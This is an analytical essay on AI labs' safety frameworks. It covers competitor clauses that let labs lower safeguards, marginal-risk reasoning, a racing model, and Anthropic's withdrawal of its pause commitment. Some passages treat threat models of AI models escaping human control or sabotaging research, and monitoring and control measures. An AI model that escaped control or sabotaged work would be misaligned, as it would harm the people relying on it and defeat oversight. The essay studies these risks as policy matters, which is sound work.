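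Anthropic's first exception resembled METR's conditions of the same month. It applied to "a clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent catastrophe, and only where AI would help to stop it. A competitor would not have qualified just for having poor safeguards. A year later, Anthropic widened the exception to cover such a competitor, even one that was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first, though it did have to lobby one. The revised exception also set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards.

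Google DeepMind added its first such clause to its safety framework on 4 February 2025, the day Google deleted its pledge on weapons. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones, which made the whole framework conditional. It removed that line seven months later. The September version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), includes rivals' safeguards among several factors in deciding whether a release is acceptable. It also allows Google DeepMind to treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches the protection on similar models.

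OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most demanding clause. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover critical capabilities, which OpenAI defines as those that could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, but all four conditions apply there too. In one respect, though, the clause is broader than Fortune reported, because a rival only has to develop such a model, not release it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentioned only a rival's release.

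Anthropic introduced its broad clause first, Google DeepMind followed four months later, and OpenAI did so two months after that. The timing alone is weak evidence of copying, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its new safety reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, so its staff had evidently read the document that contained Anthropic's clause. Rivals in a race to the top are supposed to copy a careful lab's good practices, but here they may also have copied its exception. OpenAI's version is better because it adds conditions.

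### What has become of the clauses

Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and was still current in December. It has rules for arguing from marginal risk instead. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals pose anyway, it has to explain:

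- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how the comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that contains it.

The same policy has an appendix under which competition can raise safeguards. If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. It makes a stronger promise about highly capable models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own model until it is at least as safe. This promise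 does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps most of the September wording. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. In August it promised to revise the framework.

No lab appears to have announced that it was using a competitor clause. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". In August, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. This was an obvious opportunity to use such a clause, but OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of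 training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI did not mention what any rival was doing.

### Risk compared with what

Suppose existing models create a 2% chance of a biological attack in a given year, and a new model raises it to 2.1%. The absolute risk is 2.1%, and the new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Labs have good reason to use marginal risk, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, while testers can at least compare what people can do with and without a model.

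A model's marginal risk depends on whether the lab compares it with a world without AI, the tools of a particular year, the lab's own previous model or a competitor's model. All three labs use a fixed baseline for at least some of their judgments. OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for one of its thresholds, compares with the best models of 2023. If the baseline is a competitor's model, each release of a more dangerous model makes the next developer's marginal risk look smaller. A lab with a competitor clause therefore uses a fixed standard to decide how dangerous its model is, but the standard it uses to decide how much protection the model needs changes with competitors' releases.

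Other industries use marginal risk differently. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This also compares one system with another, but the baseline is good current practice, while a competitor clause uses a baseline near the worst. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

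### What a lab would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the decision to lower safeguards into three judgements. The lab has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Labs have trouble telling whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A lab knows much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor's announcements may be selective or exaggerated, as Anthropic's was for Claude 3. A lab that believed such an announcement might wrongly conclude that a rival had crossed a threshold and needlessly drop its own safeguards.

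Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some of them secret, for commercial reasons or so that attackers cannot study them, and two labs may use different methods that work equally well. A lab can learn something by attacking a rival's public model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models by agreement. But such tests show little about how well a company guards against theft, or how it monitors accounts and bans users. Williams and colleagues add that labs seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring even their own safeguards.

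These mistakes are unlikely to cancel out. A lab under commercial pressure has a motive to overestimate its rival's capabilities and underestimate its rival's caution, and both errors make weaker safeguards easier to justify. Even without bias, a lab that is right 80% of the time on each of the three judgements, with independent errors, will get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

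For deliberate misuse, the third judgement depends on how criminals choose their tools. Imagine a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, and two equally capable models, one of which already has weak safeguards. For the total risk to stay level when the second lab weakens its own, Williams and colleagues argue that three conditions must hold:

1. **Awareness.** The terrorist knows that the first model will help. Many people try only the best-known chatbot, so a famous lab that lowers its safeguards may give help to someone who would never have found the obscure alternative.
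2. **Low switching costs.** The terrorist can easily move to the first model. Switching between chatbots is usually easy, but a model that users have to download and run themselves may require expensive hardware and technical skill.
3. **No complementarity.** Using both models is no better than using one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

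The weak model's developer may repair its safeguards, or a government may force it to. That solves the problem if only one model is unsafe, but if a second lab has lowered its safeguards in the meantime, the terrorist can use that lab's model instead. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved, a serious gap that would be easy to fix.

### Accidents and loss of control

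The argument for the clauses is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who already has one good tool may not need another. It is weaker for accidents, because each company that lowers its safeguards adds to the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives disastrous medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 10 million users will harm 10 people. If a company with 500 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it will harm another 500.

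This objection is sound, but it matters less for the clauses than Williams and colleagues suggest. Their examples include bad health advice and chatbots that worsen mental illness. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework's clause covers safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI could not use the clause to justify weaker protection for suicidal users.

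The clauses cover loss of control, where the reasoning behind them fails badly. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, and a second lab cites it to justify releasing a model with the same 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The second lab has added 0.99 percentage points of risk, compared with the 1 point it would have added without the rival, so the rival's recklessness is almost no excuse. With five such models, the total risk is 4.9%.

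The risks may not be independent. If both labs used the same flawed training method, their models might fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case where either both cause a disaster or neither does, the total risk stays at 1%. But escaped models might also help each other, for example by exchanging code, which could raise the total above 1.99%. To rely on the overlap between the risks, a lab would have to show that its own model shares its rival's flaws.

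Google DeepMind seems to recognise the difference. Its framework lists rivals' safeguards among the factors it may consider when it releases a model that people could misuse, but not in the corresponding list for models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. Both lists are only examples, so this is not a firm rule, but it is a sensible distinction that OpenAI's clause does not make.

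### Ten small increases

Even if every lab judged its own marginal risk correctly, the total risk could still rise a lot. Neither Anthropic's "small" increase nor OpenAI's condition of no meaningful increase comes with a number. Suppose labs relax their safeguards ten times in succession, and each time the lab accepts a 5% rise over the level of risk just before its decision. The risk would end up at 1.05 to the power of 10, or 1.63 times its original level. A 1% chance of catastrophe would become 1.63%, although no lab approved an increase of more than 5%.

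A fixed baseline would expose this early. The total increase from the starting level passes 10% at the second step, and the lab taking that step would have to defend the whole increase. The labs already measure capabilities against fixed baselines, so they could presumably do the same here.

A single careless developer could also bring standards down all at once. Suppose three labs each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks half. Under OpenAI's condition, the three could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the fourth. The condition prevents an endless spiral, because a lab that has to stay more protective than its rival gives that rival no excuse to go lower. But the least careful lab still roughly determines the others' standards, unless they take the condition about total risk seriously.

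### When matching a careless rival pays

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of pressure in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the two-team version, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus caution wins the race. The winner's level of caution is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

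A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the lab minds losing. If e = 0, the lab does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now take a lab that is behind by an amount Δ, facing a rival with caution s. If it lets the rival win, it can expect a value of (1 − e) × s. To win, it must cut its own caution to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. Cutting is the better choice when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to

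e × s > Δ

So a lab gains by reducing its caution enough to overtake its rival if it minds losing enough and is not too far behind. For example, if the leader's caution is 0.9, the capability gap (Δ) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.5, accepting defeat is worth 0.45 to the trailing lab and cutting caution is worth almost 0.7. The trailing lab therefore cuts, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to just over 30%. The leader can then win again by reducing its own caution slightly, and the trailing lab responds in the same way. This continues until the leader's caution falls to Δ ÷ e, here 0.4, where the trailing lab no longer gains by going lower and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the two labs are equally capable, Δ is zero and any enmity drives caution to zero.

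In the model, a leader can be more careful than its rival by up to Δ and still win, so it can keep OpenAI's promise to stay more protective. A lab that is behind can win only by being less careful than the leader. If OpenAI kept its promise while trailing, the clause would let it fall behind more slowly but not overtake the leader.

In this model, a lab that cared only about avoiding disaster would have e = 0 and would never gain by being less cautious. To justify matching a careless rival, a safety-focused lab needs to appeal to the benefits of its presence at the frontier (b in the inequality), which the model leaves out.

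The model also leaves out much that would restrain the labs. It describes a single race with one winner, but real labs release new systems every few months and can respond to each other. A rival that expects others to match its cuts has less to gain from making them, so an openly announced clause might discourage the first cut. The model also omits governments and customers who will pay for a safer product. However, it is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since several dangerous systems may be in use at once, and their risks add up.

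Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The clauses could therefore add to the danger, since a lab must investigate a rival's capabilities before using one. But in their model, a lab cannot learn that its rival is more careful than it feared, which is the kind of information most likely to calm a race.

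### The case for having a clause

Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A filter against biological weapons will also block some biologists doing legitimate work. If a safeguard no longer prevents any harm, a lab could spend the money on one that does.

This argument is strongest when a model with the same dangerous ability is free to download, widely known and easy to run. Its developer cannot recall it, and a terrorist has little reason to try any other model. A clause limited to such cases would be much easier to defend than the ones the labs wrote. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept a version of this argument for protection against theft, since it lets a lab compare its model with openly available ones. Williams and colleagues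 say it is unclear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

The other argument for a clause is that it encourages honesty. A lab that has promised never to lower its safeguards may break the promise quietly, or rewrite it, when the pressure becomes too great. An agreed exception lets the lab say what it is doing. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's clause partly for this reason, arguing that the clause could make it "cheaper for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate". Its author did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than a rival, but thought a public promise to do so, with evidence, was better than none.

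This is a good argument for an exception that a lab can only use openly. But OpenAI's framework also allows a less public way to lower safeguards. Before a release, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models. None of the clause's four conditions applies to that assessment. The panel could accept weaker safeguards because a competitor's were weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce the adjustment.

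OpenAI would have reasons to lower its safeguards quietly instead of invoking the exception. Williams and colleagues warn that a company which recognises a risk, installs safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor could be at greater legal risk, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It might also lose the public's trust. The framework's main standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is vague enough that OpenAI's leaders could decide weaker safeguards are sufficient and not need the exception.

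## Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic said it would stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. The competitor clause was an exception to this pause commitment. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), arguing that a careful lab that stops alone might leave the world less safe.

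### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first RSP, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and it required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly blank because it did not yet know what safeguards those models would need. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the rules for a model's level.

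Mowshowitz writes that many people worried about AI saw the commitment to pause as a compromise, under which Anthropic could keep building while it met its own conditions and would stop when it could not meet them.

Anthropic's staff described the promise in strong terms. When a critic complained in 2023 that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the bold text on the second page. Oliver Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, who was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

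Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the RSP, so its board could release the company from the commitment to pause. The comparison to Ulysses, who could not untie himself from the mast, was therefore never quite right.

Anthropic also loosened some early rules that it had failed to meet. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, that some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that others were not designed to establish the required safety margin. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. These were minor lapses, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic reported them.

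### Two changes in 2025 that cited no rival

In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4 by setting capability thresholds and designing tests to warn that a model was approaching them. Version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, dropped the promise about tests. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so the rule would add needless complexity. The summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider every threshold whenever the company upgraded its safeguards.

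The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quotes a spokesperson calling the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its current RSP contained thresholds for ASL-4, and Lovely added this to the article, noting that the promised warning tests were still missing. Anthropic had therefore kept part of its promise. Its reason for dropping the rest was sensible, so the company could easily have announced it on its website.

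The other change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It concerned the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised.

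Anthropic argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was many amateurs getting help with weapons, which they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that could do AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

The argument about amateurs is convincing, but the one about research models is weaker, because a hostile state would have a strong reason to steal such a model. Critics also pointed out that "sophisticated insiders" might include a large share of technical staff, and that outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. Some suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard and lowered it in time for the launch, though nobody has shown this.

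Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the RSP, has given some support to the idea that time was a factor. He wrote that staff had understood ASL-3 security in two ways, and that the stricter one, which meant stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, was unrealistic in the time available. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic was supposed to delay a model if it needed more time. However, it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 at all. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that launching under the higher standard early let it refine the protections before it needed them.

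Anthropic did not cite competition to defend either change, though competition may have influenced the launch dates. It cited complexity for one and a narrower view of the threat for the other. By the company's own account, then, competition does not explain every commitment it weakened.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, stresses that the safeguards on existing models stayed in place. The new version changed Anthropic's promises about more dangerous models. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

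| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all labs |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with security against states |
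| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, monitoring and overall risk | Show that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research or speeding it up dramatically | Carry out ambitious security research, monitor all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Show that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

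The gap between the columns is small for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. It is largest for automated research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The recommendations for automated research include controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, but Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own. The old policy presented protection against theft by states as Anthropic's own obligation, but this protection now appears only among the recommendations.

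Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, research on models' behaviour, and policy. For example, Anthropic aims to find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it, but it says the goals are not hard commitments. By April it had met two of them, by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

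Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger already posed by rivals' models.

According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Including internal models is an improvement, but Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

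### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 introduced the appendix on competitors, which covers three situations. If a competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it. The other two situations involve highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If every competitor with such a model is careful, Anthropic will delay its own until it is as safe. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

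The promise about leading commits Anthropic to wait only as long as its lead lasts. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make its models safe, it would be free to continue once competitors caught up, with the safety work unfinished. Those months could still be valuable, and the constrained-actor account predicts that a lab will use a lead this way. Whether Anthropic has ever had to keep this promise depends partly on what it counts as clear evidence about competitors.

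Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely kind of race, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

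If Anthropic knew everything about its competitors, the two policies would often lead to the same result. They differ most when it is unsure. For highly capable models, the rules compare roughly as follows:

| What Anthropic knows | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards or a pause | Match them or delay |
| At least one such competitor lacks them | May lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | Only Anthropic's own plan |
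| Too little to tell | Strong safeguards or a pause | Only Anthropic's own plan, plus its best judgement |
| No competitor is close | Strong safeguards or a pause | A strong safety argument, or delay while the lead lasts |

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In many cases it will therefore follow its default, which is now to continue. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now cross a threshold before any competitor does, even if this adds a lot of risk.

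Karnofsky does not expect much from the appendix. He sees it as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He did not want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked proof that its competitors were careful, because that might commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thought wise.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

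In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful lab paused alone. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

This is a forecast about competitors, and outsiders cannot check it as they could check OpenAI's Gulf deals, because the situation it describes can arise only if a careful lab pauses. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic made it less likely that anyone would find out whether rivals would exploit a pause, ignore it or follow it. The forecast may well be right, but no careful lab will test it if they all rely on it.

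Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping would not help anyone. He denied that the new policy was a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

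Anthropic explained its decision more fully in its announcement of the new policy, giving three reasons. First, it could not tell whether its models had crossed some thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they ended, stronger models were available. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, says that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

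Only the political point is mainly about other people's choices. If Anthropic had no competitors, danger would still be hard to measure and much of the security problem would remain, though the company could spend years solving it.

Anthropic also says it could have defined the later levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have betrayed the purpose of the RSP. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice.

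### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the following month. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge, but his defence of the rewrite is more candid than the company's documents. He does not think today's models pose a high risk of catastrophe, or that the lack of regulation is new. In his view, the main reason for the rewrite was to correct design flaws.

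He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the policies. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards sooner, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. ASL-3 achieved some of this. Anthropic needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and he believes those teams would not have cooperated without a public goal. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

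The goals for ASL-4 did not have this effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then, which he thought impossible without a pause that might last years. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares the new approach to a runner who trains for a personal best and ends up faster than one who tries to break the world record.

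His most troubling claim is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it might have to pause, which would do it great harm. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards closer to ready, than they were, but he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision.

Events that month fit his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The old rule would have added little work, because it mainly required a written argument about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic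 had already published a similar report on Opus 4.6. A critic could still see the change as a lab dropping a rule just before it became a burden.

The argument about distorted judgement is the best part of Karnofsky's defence, but it still depends on competition, since a pause would be so damaging mainly because competitors would continue. The argument also supports a different remedy, which is to have someone else judge a company's models if the company cannot be trusted to do so when the answer might cost it a lot of money. Karnofsky agrees that outside review should ideally begin earlier than version 3.0 requires, but says that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do it, and that Anthropic was already trying out reviews voluntarily.

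He also answers several objections to the timing and the message:

- **Would other labs take the change as permission to race?** He thinks no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it.
- **Was Anthropic giving up on cooperation too soon?** He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so no offer of mutual restraint would win them over.
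- **Would a pause alert the public?** It might in future, but without clear evidence of danger he expects that it would make Anthropic look deluded and help competitors to recruit and raise money.
- **Why not wait until the old rules required a pause?** He thinks a retreat at the last moment would have sent a worse signal, and that the old rules were already harming the company's safety work.

Regulators might conclude from the change that labs' safety recommendations should not be taken seriously, or that governments cannot leave safety to the companies. Karnofsky thinks both conclusions are partly true. He has written down the circumstances in which he would favour Anthropic pausing alone, but has kept the document private. Publishing it would let outsiders see whether the company was approaching those circumstances, without committing Anthropic to anything.

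Karnofsky now thinks that METR's conditions for continuing past a limit, which he helped to draft, were partly mistaken. They depended on a lab at some point knowing that its models were dangerous and being able to say so. Nine months after Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomised trial. Karnofsky's criticism is fair for any rule that requires a lab to declare an emergency. But under the original RSP, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate even if no one had proved that its models were dangerous.

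Chris Painter of METR told Time that without clear thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm, an effect he called "frog-boiling". He approved of the Risk Reports and public goals, but took the change as more evidence that society was unprepared, since methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. Karnofsky would answer that the alarm never worked as intended. That is true of its effect on governments and other companies, but the ASL-3 threshold did work inside Anthropic, which added safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger.

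### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old RSP and that it broke a promise. He calls the policy unworkable, given what Anthropic is trying to do, and says the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a pause, but not because of the RSP. If the RSP were the reason, Anthropic would look as if it had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and wanted to hold others back.

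Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He would rather Anthropic back out openly now than quietly when the rule applies, and says hardly anyone wants it to pause merely because it once said it would. But he thinks people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between labs and governments harder. He thinks Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for anything it can cancel. He expects the company to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse for almost any release, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

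Hubinger replied that his 2023 comment was about where the policy's lines were, not whether they might change. This is a fair reading of the exchange, since he was answering someone who had called the conditions unclear. But Anthropic itself used equally strong language, so his reply does not settle much. As late as May 2025, the company opened its RSP by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

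Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early policy and many employees had made the promises sound much more binding than they turned out to be. He wrote that this showed poor judgement and that he was among those at fault. He still prefers version 3.0, though he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

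Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. He said the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas answered that Anthropic had not decided this at any single moment. Staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. He accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but said it was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked.

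For more than a year, people at Anthropic discussed replacing the pause commitment while the company continued to publish it. Anthropic did not have to announce every draft, and its board approved the change only shortly before its release. But the company knew how outsiders understood the promise and could have warned them that it was under review.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the wrong impression. He is less convinced that it broke a promise, and says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He had always expected the first RSP to change fundamentally, as other new projects he worked on had. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent about this, and directs his complaint at other Anthropic employees.

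There is no evidence that Anthropic violated the pause commitment while it was in force. The company withdrew the commitment before it had to pause, using the procedure set out in the RSP, so in a narrow sense it kept its word. But people value a promise to pause because it is supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to face that situation. Someone who took a job or gave up a campaign for regulation because of the promise would be affected in much the same way whether Anthropic broke it or withdrew it.

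### The options Anthropic had

Williams and Freund compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

1. It could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards were inadequate. By its own reasoning, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause when the time came. That would have given it a reason to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
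3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures, as it did.

They prefer the third, though their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. They had never thought a pause likely, and they consider honesty about this better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps moved governments to act, but a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other labs will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

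The objection to the competitor clause also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic is still allowed to argue from marginal risk, the risk its models add to what already exists, so it still has a reason to underestimate that risk. Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a useful check but doesn't remove this incentive.

Anthropic could also have replaced its open-ended commitment with a limited one, such as a pause of up to two months when its safeguards were inadequate. The company's best argument concerns a pause that might last years, and it applies much less to a short one. Cancelling a release in September 2026 delayed OpenAI by seven weeks, but the company stayed at the frontier. A short pause would not have made a model secure against foreign states, but it would have given Anthropic time to fix smaller problems, publish its evidence and ask others to pause too. Karnofsky's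 general answer is that nobody can say far enough in advance when a pause would be wise, but this is a weaker objection to a two-month pause than to a two-year one.

Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would not have depended on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in the Roadmap, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Mowshowitz likewise complained that Anthropic's leaders had rarely explained the full danger or called for rules, even though they blamed the lack of rules. Amodei's proposals that autumn for binding limits on frontier labs partly answered this complaint, though they came more than six months after Anthropic had withdrawn its own limit.

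### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. In version 3.1, published in April, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is accurate because a company can pause without a policy that permits it.

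Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This improved accountability, since it lets someone other than the company's managers start a review.

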